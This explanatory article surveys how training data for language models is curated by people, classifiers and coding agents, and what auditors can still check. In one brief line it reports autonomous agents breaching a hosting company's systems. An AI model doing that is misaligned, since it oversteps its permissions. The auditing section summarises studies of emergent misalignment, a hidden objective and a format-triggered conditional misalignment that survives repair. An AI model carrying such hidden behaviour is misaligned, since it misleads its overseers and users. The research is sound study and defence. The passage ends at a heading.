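# Human and Automated Curation of AI Training Data: Whether People Remain Necessary and What Can Still Be Audited

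## What curating training data involves and why auditors examine it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples. Curating those examples means deciding what the model should become good at, where to look for material, what to keep, what to write from scratch, how to grade it, and how much of each kind to use. For a long time people made these decisions with the help of fairly simple programs, but models now make many of them. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts in mid-2024 for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* and found models writing or grading data at nearly every stage of development.

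Whether people still need to curate a model's training data, and what anyone can check afterwards if they don't, depend on which data and which part of the job are in question. They also depend on what the people are supposed to be necessary for.

### What counts as data

Developers train a language model in stages, and the word "data" means something different in each.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The data are documents such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. One well-documented example is the family of six open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Roughly 10 trillion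 tokens of the family's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them, and nobody verified most of that text. The team did not check the maths solutions against reference answers or run the generated code.

The team chose not to filter strictly because it treats every token as a small training example, to be predicted from the text before it. A maths solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound working, and a strict filter would discard those along with the mistake.

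Many developers now add a middle phase between pretraining and the later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines this phase as smaller and more specialised than pretraining but larger than the stages that follow. For the K2 flagship, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

In supervised fine-tuning, the data are usually demonstrations that pair a request with an answer, and the model learns to produce answers of that kind. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have also fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents in the style of pretraining text, including fictional stories and pieces about who Claude is, to see how they shape behaviour.

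In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task rather than an answer to copy, and supplies a verifier, which is a program or model that determines whether an attempt succeeded. In the K2 flagship's training, the model acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, the verifier scored the outcome, and the update made the successful behaviour more likely. Because the model generates the text it learns from during training, the developer can curate only the tasks, the environments and the verifier in advance.

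These last two stages can come in either order. The K2 Team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and then fine-tuned the result on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations to fill the gaps they had found.

### Who judges, who writes the rules, who sets the goals

"People curate the data" can describe different jobs. People can judge single items, deciding that a page is junk or an answer is wrong. They can also write rules for judging items, such as a filter that drops every page below some quality score. And somebody has to set the goals that the rules serve, such as "good at long coding tasks" or "doesn't give dangerous medical advice".

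Judging single items is probably what most people picture, and for pretraining it was never the general method. It couldn't have been. By the rule of thumb that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives its users, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Take 15 trillion tokens and a reader who manages 250 words a minute:

15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion words ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes

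45 billion minutes ≈ 86,000 years

That figure assumes one person reading without a break at 250 words a minute, which is slightly fast. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and put the average for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which raises the total to about 90,000 years. To finish within a year, a developer would need 375,000 staff, each reading for 2,000 hours at 250 words a minute. These estimates are rough because the three-quarters rule doesn't hold for code or other languages, but no plausible correction would make it practical to read everything. Even skimming would take too long. The K2 Team ran classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,500 years.

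Sets of fine-tuning demonstrations used to be small enough to read in full, but they have grown too large for that. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts Alpaca, an early set of 52,000 demonstrations, at around 10 million tokens. By the same arithmetic, one person could read that in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Tülu 3, a later set, has about 500 million tokens and would take 25,000 hours. OpenThoughts 3 has on the order of 10 billion tokens and would take half a million hours, and the K2 flagship's 330 billion tokens of demonstrations would take more than 16 million.

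People still check individual items, but only a sample of them. The practitioners who spoke to Kapania and colleagues called this "spot-checking" or "eyeballing", and several described it as a bottleneck that their companies had little patience for. One of them caught a fault this way after asking a model to write test prompts reflecting a range of social and cultural identities. Scrolling through the output, the practitioner found that all the responses were about tacos, because a single example that mentioned Mexican food had leaked into every request. This fault was easy to spot because it appeared in every item, and one that appeared in only one item in a thousand would be harder to find by sampling.

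Human effort has instead concentrated on the rules. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "data policy" for an executable rule that takes a pool of candidate data and returns a training set within a fixed budget. Researchers had already automated many of the individual operations, such as removing duplicates or rewriting text, but the team reports that people still decided which technique to use, how to adapt it, and when to give up on it after a noisy test result. The team then gave that job to coding agents, which did well enough to show that rule-writing won't necessarily remain human work either.

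However, the researchers fixed the starting model, the training recipe, the data budget and the tests, and the agents could not edit any of them. The tests turn the goal into a score, so even an agent that writes an excellent data policy in this setting is serving a goal that someone else chose.

Anthropic's training of Claude splits the work in a similar way. People write a document, the constitution, that describes how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude then uses it to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. The company's older account, *Claude's Constitution*, reports that the model in that experiment received no human data on harmlessness. People judged no individual items for that trait, but they still picked every principle. I would not rely too much on this division, because a broad principle leaves a lot for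 the model to interpret.

### Necessary for what?

People might be necessary for capability, meaning that a model trained without their choices would be worse at its tasks. This is the easiest version of the claim to test, since a developer can train with and without the human contribution and compare scores. Human judgement doesn't always improve the results. The K2 Team compared data mixes in small training runs, then fitted scaling laws to predict how each mix would do in a much larger model. The mix that did best in the small runs was predicted to do worst of the three at the larger size, and the team followed the prediction, although the predicted gap between best and worst was only about two points. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that synthetic data has not replaced human data uniformly.

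People might also be necessary for getting the behaviour the developer intended. High scores can't settle this, because a very capable model can still do things its developer never wanted. Somebody has to specify the intended behaviour and notice when the model departs from it. That could take only a few dozen pages of principles and some checking, but it would still be necessary.

Curation also matters for accountability. Howe (2023), in *AI is Reducing to Data Curation*, argues that training on huge, weakly curated samples of the internet leaves the end user with the whole burden of finding errors, biases and legal problems. He contrasts this with scientific uses such as weather prediction, where researchers train models on precise, objectively correct inputs. A model that selects data more skilfully than any person might reduce the errors that reach users, but it would not give an injured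 user anyone to hold responsible. A company can always name a responsible employee, but this means little if that employee cannot find out what went into the model and why.

### What an auditor would want to know

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that an organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper argues for outside auditors because companies would otherwise be checking their own work. The deepest level of access it describes, "white-box" access, includes both the training data and the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

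Some evidence suggests that this access helps auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell how much the data contributed. Real investigators often get far less. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only external investigation, spending six days on seven questions agreed in advance.

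Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can establish four things about training data: what it contained, why the developer or its software included it, how it affected the model, and whether anyone can change that effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, which the researchers defined as showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts. This spread from one narrow fault to general bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. About ten of the 44 test prompts were also about health, so part of the score comes from questions close to the training material, but the rest covered topics such as making money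 quickly or ruling the world.

**What was in it?** If auditors have the file, one doctor could check all 6,000 answers in 500 hours, at five minutes each. The checker would need to be a doctor or have similar expertise, because the subtly wrong answers contain more technical detail than the obviously wrong ones and don't stand out. Mild misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were wrong. Most outsiders never get the file. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 indicators of disclosure about pretraining. The average release met 8.9 of them, and none met the indicator for giving outsiders access to the data.

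For reinforcement learning, auditors would need to examine more than the file. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model to give advice on health and other subjects, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and broad misalignment appeared in many of these subjects. Because the fault was in the grader, an auditor who read only the questions would have found nothing wrong.

**Why did it get in?** In this case the answer is on record, because the researchers asked for wrong answers and published the prompts. If the same 6,000 exchanges turned up in a company's training set, they could be the result of sabotage, a weak generator model, or a filter that treated technical detail as a sign of quality. Each cause would need a different remedy, but the text alone wouldn't show which one was responsible. Auditors would need a provenance record, which logs where each item came from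 and what changed, scored or admitted it. Even a detailed log may not adequately explain why a choice was made. Kang and colleagues saved every script, dataset and test result that their agents produced, and found that the agents often justified a choice with something as vague as "increase diversity".

Wang and colleagues could tell what effect the dataset as a whole had, because they also trained on the correct answers and the misalignment did not appear. It is harder to tell which answers caused the misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated the influence of each example in the car, career and education advice from the same OpenAI collection, then tested the estimates by retraining. A model trained on the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered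 that to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. All of the examples were bad advice, so a reviewer could have labelled them all correctly and still not known which ones mattered most.

Further fine-tuning can sometimes reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model with insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misalignment to 0.1% on their tests. They did not try this on the medical model, which may be harder to repair. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping fine-tuning early usually avoids emergent misalignment with little loss of task performance, but that with reckless medical advice the misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

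The repair may also be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models then passed the standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers again when asked to respond in the format of Python code, which resembled the original bad data. An auditor can find that trigger only by knowing or guessing what the bad data looked like. Removing the bad answers and retraining from an earlier version of the model is more reliable, but it also requires knowing which answers were bad.

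## How models select data from a pool

Developers who want to keep bad data out of a model and auditors who want to remove it afterwards both have to identify which items are bad. Developers give much of that job to curator models, which score, select or reject training data for another model. Curation methods differ mainly in their standard for good data, which can come from a set of examples, a larger model's grades, an even spread of topics, or results on a test. Leavitt's *Automated Curation of Foundation-Scale Pretraining Datasets* describes a production pipeline that combines methods to curate trillions of tokens.

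### Comparing documents with a reference set

One common method starts from a small reference set of text that someone already considers good, such as Wikipedia articles or clear answers from a forum. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual steps. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in their experiments), so that similar documents get similar lists. The developer takes equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the unfiltered pool, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier then scores every document x in the pool. For a perfect classifier the score would be:

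s(x) = p_ref(x) ÷ (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

Here p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and in the pool, respectively. A kind of document that is four times as common in the reference set as in the pool scores 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The developer decides what share of the pool to keep, which determines the threshold.

Take an invented pool of 1,000 documents, with invented scores:

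| Kind of document | Number | Score | Keep 20% | Keep 25% | Keep 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 100 | 0.9 | kept | kept | kept |
| Textbook chapters | 100 | 0.8 | kept | kept | kept |
| Advertisements written as articles | 50 | 0.7 | lost | kept | kept |
| Forum threads on boiler repair | 150 | 0.6 | lost | lost | kept |
| Product listings | 400 | 0.3 | lost | lost | lost |
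| Garbled text | 200 | 0.1 | lost | lost | lost |

If the developer keeps 20% of the documents, the threshold is 0.8 and the result looks clean, but the forum threads with boiler advice are all gone. Keeping 25% adds the advertisements but none of the threads. To get the threads back, the developer has to keep 40%, and one in eight of those documents is an advertisement. No threshold can keep the threads and remove the advertisements, because the classifier ranked the advertisements higher.

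The method does improve test results. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters (weights) on filtered text, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as they kept a smaller share of the pool. But the strictest filters often made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. This is because the formula scores a document by how rare similar text is in the pool as well as how common it is in the reference set. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing junk rather than finding more text like the examples.

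The researchers also tested whether a much larger reference set would make filtering unnecessary. They used the top-scoring 20% of the pool as an enlarged reference set, filtered again against it, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the enlarged set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the refiltered text reached 53.8%.

### Copying a larger model's grades

FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages from 2024, relied on a large model's opinion instead of a reference set. Running that large model over the whole web would have cost too much, so it graded a sample and a much smaller model learned to imitate the grades. As Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, describe it, the procedure is roughly this:

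```
write a prompt that explains how to grade a page from 0 to 5
for each page in a sample:
    grade = large_model(prompt, page)
train small_model to predict the grade from the page
for each page in the pool:
    keep the page if small_model(page) >= 3
```

The small model has 110 million parameters and can read up to 512 tokens, or a little under 400 words. Its grades depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had another model rewrite 100,000 web documents to look like Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two newer classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of documents that originally scored 2 or lower passed the threshold of 3 after rewriting. These percentages are approximate because the automatic rewriting introduced some errors. A spammer or propagandist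 could rewrite pages the same way to raise their scores.

Part of the problem comes from the large model. When master's students graded 100 of the documents using the same instructions, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

Grading by a model still helps in languages with less curated text. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model consistently did better when its pretraining continued on filtered Romanian text rather than unfiltered text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) instead groups similar documents, estimates the quality of each group, and keeps the good groups. This lets a limited number of grades cover a large pool, but it also discards good documents that fall in bad groups.

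### Spreading the selection across topics

A filter that judges documents one at a time can still produce an unbalanced training set, with a million good pages on one subject and ten on another. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with repeated rounds of k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into k groups so that each item sits near the average of its group. A single round on web data creates many groups for popular subjects and few for rare ones, so the method then clusters the group averages, then the averages of those groups, and so on. At each level, it also recalculates the averages from a limited number of items per group, so that popular subjects have less influence.

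Selection then runs down the tree, dividing the budget at each branch. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, give the rule for a branch with budget B, in which group j holds m_j items:

quota for group j = min(q, m_j)

The number q is the largest whole number that keeps the total within B, and any places left over go to randomly chosen groups that still have items. Suppose a pool holds 800 pictures of dogs, 150 of bridges and 50 of fungi, and the budget is 200. A random sample would contain about 160 dogs, 30 bridges and 10 fungi. Under the rule, q is 75, so the selection contains 75 dogs, 75 bridges and all 50 fungi.

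Vo and colleagues tested the method on web images, satellite images and text, and report that it beat uncurated data and did at least as well as manually curated data. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on an image model from Meta, reports applying the method to about 17 billion Instagram pictures and keeping 1.689 billion. Compared with the raw pool, clustering raised accuracy on iNaturalist, a test of identifying species, from 70.1% to 81.3%, but lowered it slightly on one version of the ImageNet object-recognition test, from 80.1% to 79.4%. A competing method, which retrieved pictures similar to those in datasets that people had chosen, scored higher on both tests, at 86.0% and 84.0%. The best results on all five tests came from combining the clustered pictures, the retrieved pictures and standard public datasets.

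More recent gains from clustering are smaller. Huang and colleagues cut 85 million images to 40 million by removing damaged files and near-duplicates and then balancing the rest. With the same amount of training, the smaller set raised the score on a test of labelling every part of a scene from 52.1 to 53.5, and raised four object-recognition scores by a point or less.

Comparisons between finished models are less clear. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a model trained on 161 million images without such balancing. On tests that need detail from every part of an image, it matched or beat models trained on the clustered collections, which the paper attributes to the model's training objective. This is evidence against the need for balancing, but not against automated selection, because most of the images still came from automated retrieval.

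The size of the smallest groups also limits how well balancing works. In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, Chen (2025) found that the smallest groups of tissue images were used up so quickly that any selection larger than 1% of the pool stayed markedly unbalanced. The invented example has the same problem, since it contains only 50 fungi however large the budget is.

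### Selecting for an effect on a target

None of these methods directly asks whether a document will help with the task the developer cares about. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gets closer with benchmark-targeted ranking, which uses similarity to test questions as a stand-in for usefulness. Each example question ranks a sample of ten million web documents by how similar they are to it, and a document's score depends on its best rank:

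score(d) = max over all questions i of v(rank of d for question i)

The function v gives a higher value to a better rank, so a document needs to be close to only one question to score well. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which documents are in the top 10% and used it to score the rest of the pool. They ranked documents against the benchmarks' training questions and removed those that overlapped with the test questions, which reduces the chance that the model had already seen the answers.

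The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare selection methods. To reach the same accuracy as their method, training on DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered dataset from 2024, took about 2.1 times as much compute, and training on unfiltered data took about 4.7 times as much. Selecting data to match the ten tests reduced the models' broader ability somewhat. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat those trained with earlier filters on the original ten.

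A learned data rater drops similarity and works from the effect of training itself. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, trained one at Google DeepMind:

```
repeat:
    take a batch of training text
    the rater gives each item x a score f(x)
    weight(x) = exp(f(x)) / sum of exp(f) over the batch
    update a language model, counting each item by its weight
    measure the model's loss on held-out text
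    adjust the rater in the direction that lowers that loss
```

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The team can make the adjustment by working backwards through the language model's updates to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the final loss. Influence functions also estimate the effect of single items, though researchers mostly apply them to models that have finished training.

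The finished rater discards the lowest-scoring text, which included garbled characters and scanning errors. For a model with one billion parameters, this saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match ordinary training. Those savings came on loosely filtered datasets. The improvement was minor on C4, which its creators had already filtered heavily. Training the rater takes about 58.4% as much compute as training one such model, so the method saves compute overall only when the same rater selects data for several models or a much larger one.

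Developers also use estimated effects to decide how much of each kind of data to include. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one well-known method, RegMix, which divides the pool into domains such as code and scientific papers. RegMix trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures of 17 domains and fitted a function f that predicts the result from the proportions. It then looks for the mixture

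w = (w₁, …, w₁₇), with w₁ + … + w₁₇ = 1,

for which f predicts the best result. A newer version, *RegMix-D* (2026), lets the mixture change during training, and it beat RegMix with only 128 tiny models. There is a limit to how far any such method can favour a small domain. As *LinMix* (2026) points out, a large share for a small domain means repeating the same documents, and the benefit shrinks after a few passes.

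Results from tiny models can also be misleading. The K2 Team's best small-scale mixture was predicted to do worst at full size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) explains that small models' test scores are noisy or no better than guessing. Using loss instead requires someone to choose the text on which to measure it, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that this choice alone can reverse which training data looks better.

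### How strict a filter should be

The best threshold depends on how much compute the developer has. In the benchmark-targeted ranking experiments, keeping only the top 3% of the pool worked best at 10²⁰ operations of training compute, and extrapolating the trend gave about 30% at 10²³. Calian and colleagues found that the best share to discard was the same for models from 50 million to one billion parameters, but this may not conflict with the ranking results, because they tested only small models.

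In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful. They sampled about 670 million tokens of raw web text and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. The raw text gave the worst results with little compute, but it beat all five filtered sets for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes through the data. They also added documents with their words in random order, which improved the 330-million-parameter model at every amount tested except the largest, eight times the size of the original sample.

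This is the strongest evidence against treating quality filters as permanently necessary, but it doesn't make them useless now. The team estimates that raw text may overtake a standard filter on a 240-trillion-token web crawl at around 10³⁰ operations. By the usual approximation, compute is six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters:

10³⁰ ÷ (6 × 240 trillion) ≈ 700 trillion parameters

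A model would need to be about that large to use up the budget in one pass, or have about 70 trillion parameters to use it up in ten. The experiments also measured text prediction and question answering, not whether a model gives dangerous advice. Mohri and colleagues accept that false text that resembles good text could do harm, though they did not find large amounts of it in their web data.

Strict filters cause problems much sooner in languages with less text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping the top 10% of Arabic text left so little that the researchers repeated it ten times to fill a training run of 103 billion tokens. Earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same data.

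### What people still choose

Automation has moved human judgement into a few decisions that each affect the whole pool. Someone writes the grading prompt, and its criteria determine which of billions of documents are kept. Someone also picks the reference set, which provides examples of good text. For DCLM-Baseline, researchers chose candidate sets by hand and tested them against benchmarks until they settled on a mixture of simple explanations from Reddit and a collection of instructions and answers. Models have begun to supply reference examples as well as scores. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a similar search, but its final reference set includes documents that a model had graded highly and textbook-style passages that a model had written.

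Choosing the target is harder to hand over to software. Calian and colleagues want people to specify what they want at the end of training and let the software work out how to get there. In their experiments, the target was to predict more text from the same dataset. That target depends on what the dataset contains, so a rater given a pool of spam would, in principle, select whatever text best teaches a model to predict spam. Coding agents that search for data policies, like those of Kang and colleagues, also rely on a test for their target.

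Benchmarks therefore influence which data is kept, even when nobody intends it. A developer who adjusts a filter until test scores rise is selecting for whatever the test covers, so the filter would keep the boiler threads in the invented pool only if a test happened to include questions about boilers.

### Whose text the filters remove

Quality filters remove some kinds of text more than others. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 documents in each of 26 subject areas and found that the usual thresholds heavily favour some subjects, with science among the highest scoring. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters that use Wikipedia and similar pages as their reference set tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

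Filters can also be biased against dialects. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove White Mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, contrary to what the review's evidence would suggest, so it seems unwise to guess a filter's bias without testing it.

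The same team estimated that African American Language makes up about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb, the general web collection, and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. These shares are uncertain because the team found the documents with a classifier, and native speakers who checked a sample from another collection saw features of the dialect in fewer than half. The roughly thirtyfold drop is still large. Deas and colleagues did not train models on the filtered text, so they could not measure how much worse a model becomes for speakers of the dialect, or whether the loss compounds when that model helps to filter the next pool.

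Filtering rules written by people have also been biased. C4, a web collection from 2020, used a list of forbidden words. *Data Caricatures* reports that the list reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but reduced the documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or about 37%. The list removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, but it also removed much else. Another standard rule, one of the five that Mohri and colleagues tested, keeps a page only if it contains at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common English words, which excludes most other languages by design.

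So going back to handwritten rules would not remove the bias, though the rules are easier to inspect. Anyone can read a list of forbidden words and dispute an entry, while a classifier's preferences show up only when someone tests it on the right kind of text. Dropping the filters would not solve the problem either. RedPajama-V2, which had relatively little filtering, contained the highest share of African American Language among the collections that Deas and colleagues examined, at only 0.18%. Much of the gap arises before any filter runs, when developers decide where to collect text.

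## How agents run the curation loop and write training tasks

A curator model applies a rule that somebody has already chosen. Finding a good rule takes longer, because a developer has to try one, train a model on the resulting data, check the test scores and try again. Several research teams have had agents run this loop. An agent is a language model connected to a harness, which is software that lets it read files, write code and run commands. In some experiments the agents select from existing data, and in others they write the training data themselves.

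### Choosing examples by trial and error

In Curation-Bench, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built for their coding agents, an agent controls only the data policy π, which picks a training set D_π of at most B examples from a pool. With M₀ for the starting model, T for the training procedure and E for the tests, the score is

S(π) = E(T(M₀, D_π))

In the main version, the starting model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. The pool holds 665,298 training examples and the agent may pick 10,000. It works in rounds:

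```
repeat 10 times:
    inspect the pool and the results of earlier rounds
    write or revise a script that picks 10,000 examples
    submit the selection for an automatic check
    if it passes, train the starting model on it and run 8 tests
    read the scores and write a note on what to try next
```

The automatic check covers format, size and overlap with the test questions, but it blocks a selection only when exact matches reach 10% or near-matches reach 20%.

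The starting model scored 28.8 on average, and training on the whole pool raised that to 37.1. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 33.7 when it ran on the model Claude Opus 4.7. It therefore recovered

(33.7 − 28.8) ÷ (37.1 − 28.8) ≈ 59%

of the full gain from about 1.5% of the pool. ICONS and ARDS, two published selection methods for this kind of data, scored 33.3 and 33.2. OpenAI's agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, scored 33.3, and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5, scored 33.2 and 32.8.

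So the agents roughly matched methods that each took researchers a paper to develop. Their lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that they did better, because each agent's score is the best of its ten rounds on the same tests whose results it could see. Random selection averaged 31.9 over ten runs and reached 32.5 in its best run, so picking the best of ten added 0.6 points without any skill. A third published method, LESS, scored 33.6 after Kang and colleagues adapted it to the task, and it used about as much compute as ten agent rounds. A random sample of 100,000 examples scored 33.7.

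The agent did better on a second problem, filtering 8.8 million image-caption pairs to train a small image model. Claude Code's selection gave an average accuracy of 0.166 across 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the best published filter and 0.134 for the unfiltered pool. Repeated runs differed by about 0.004, so luck is unlikely to explain these gains.

### Why the agents kept adjusting the same settings

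In the first round of one session on the main task, Claude Code balanced the pool's sources, added more pictures containing text and dropped the examples that had no picture. That selection scored 33.06. In the second round, the agent favoured long answers and the score fell. It then mostly changed how many examples came from each source. Taking 2,500 from the largest source and 1,875 from each of the others scored 33.63, and raising the 2,500 to 3,000 scored 32.95. The final and best score, 33.74, came from taking slightly more examples from two of the smaller sources. Scores for random selections of the same size varied by a full point, so the agent was probably responding to noise some of the time.

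Kang and colleagues attribute this preference for small changes to the effort and risk of larger ones. Changing a proportion takes one line of code and keeps whatever earlier rounds got right. A different kind of policy, such as scoring every example by how badly the model predicts it, needs new code and perhaps an extra training run, and it may fail. With only ten rounds, sticking to small changes is fairly reasonable.

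The team then tried four scaffolds, or sets of extra instructions, with Claude Code. A model labelled each round by whether the agent had moved to a new kind of policy and whether the change was "shallow", meaning a local adjustment with a weak rationale.

| Instructions to the agent | Rounds with a new kind of policy | Shallow rounds | Average score | Best session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 27% | 47% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
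| List of possible strategies | 43% | 46% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 38% | 37% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Must state evidence and a hypothesis | 34% | 9% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Must cite and adapt a published method | 67% | 0% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Claude Opus 4.7 both ran the agent and assigned the labels, so the labels are not an independent judgement, but the pattern in the scores is clear enough. Telling the agent about other strategies changed its plans more than its code. It would name a sophisticated method and then adjust only a proportion or a length limit. Demanding evidence made its reasoning more careful but its results slightly worse.

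Under the last set of instructions, the agent had to read summaries of published methods, pick one that addressed a weakness in its latest results, turn it into code, and try other categories of method before returning to the same one. In the best session, several adapted methods failed first. The agent then used an idea from a 2021 paper and kept the examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicted worst. It later removed the very worst of these because they were likely to be incoherent. The resulting 10,000 examples scored 34.9, higher than the 100,000 selected by ICONS (34.5) or by ARDS (34.1).

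That impressive result came from one session, and other sessions with the same instructions scored as low as 32.6. The instructions combine several rules, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Average scores also kept rising as the team extended sessions from 10 rounds to 50.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

An agent that sees its scores after every round may fit its data to those particular tests. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this by keeping a second set of tests hidden. They gave seven models three jobs, with three runs of each, and allowed up to 20 rounds of training and testing per run.

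The agents' first task was to repair a set of examples that teach a model to call software tools. The team had deliberately corrupted the examples and did not tell the agents what was wrong. A model trained on a random sample of the damaged data scored 70.5 on the visible tests. Models trained on the agents' repaired versions scored between 80.8 and 82.0, about the same as the 81.7 reached with undamaged data. Scores on the hidden tests rose much less, from 55.2 to between 57.3 and 59.4, and stayed below the 60.2 reached with undamaged data.

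In the second job the agents organised data for a search model, which learns by comparing passages that answer a query with passages that only look relevant. Here the two sets of tests disagreed:

| Who prepared the data | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 34.4 | 31.1 |
| Seven agents (range of averages) | 36.2 to 40.5 | 26.2 to 30.2 |
| Human experts | 40.6 | 34.8 |

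Every agent beat the random sample on the visible tests but did worse than it on the hidden ones. Among the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average on the visible tests and the lowest on the hidden ones. The experts also searched for misleading passages and rearranged the data, but their version improved both scores, so the general approach doesn't explain the agents' failure. On the visible scores alone, the best agents would have seemed nearly as good as the experts.

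The third job was to teach new facts to a model whose pretraining text all dated from before 1931. The agents wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia summaries, which raised accuracy on later facts from 39.1% to between 48.4% and 60.6%. A human-designed method reached 48.4%, but it is a weak baseline because it used keywords and rules and had no language model to write text.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used hidden tests, and asked agents to improve a model in maths, code, finance, medicine and science at once. The agents searched Hugging Face's public datasets and decided what to keep. Averaged over three starting models, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 raised hidden-test scores by 2.3 points and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6. CheetahClaw, an open-source harness running DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowered them by 0.3. Maths scores tended to fall. The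 largest gain, from 23.7% to 38.5% in medicine, came partly from teaching a model to end its answer with an option letter, which it had often failed to do before.

These results depend on the harness as much as on the model. When Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in all three harnesses, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw, though they ran it only once in each.

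Runs of the same agent also had more datasets in common than runs of different agents. To compare two runs, the team divided the number of datasets that both used by the number that either used. The average was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents. The same-agent average barely changed when the two runs trained different models, so the agents seem to have returned to the same sources regardless of what each model lacked.

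### What the agents did with more feedback

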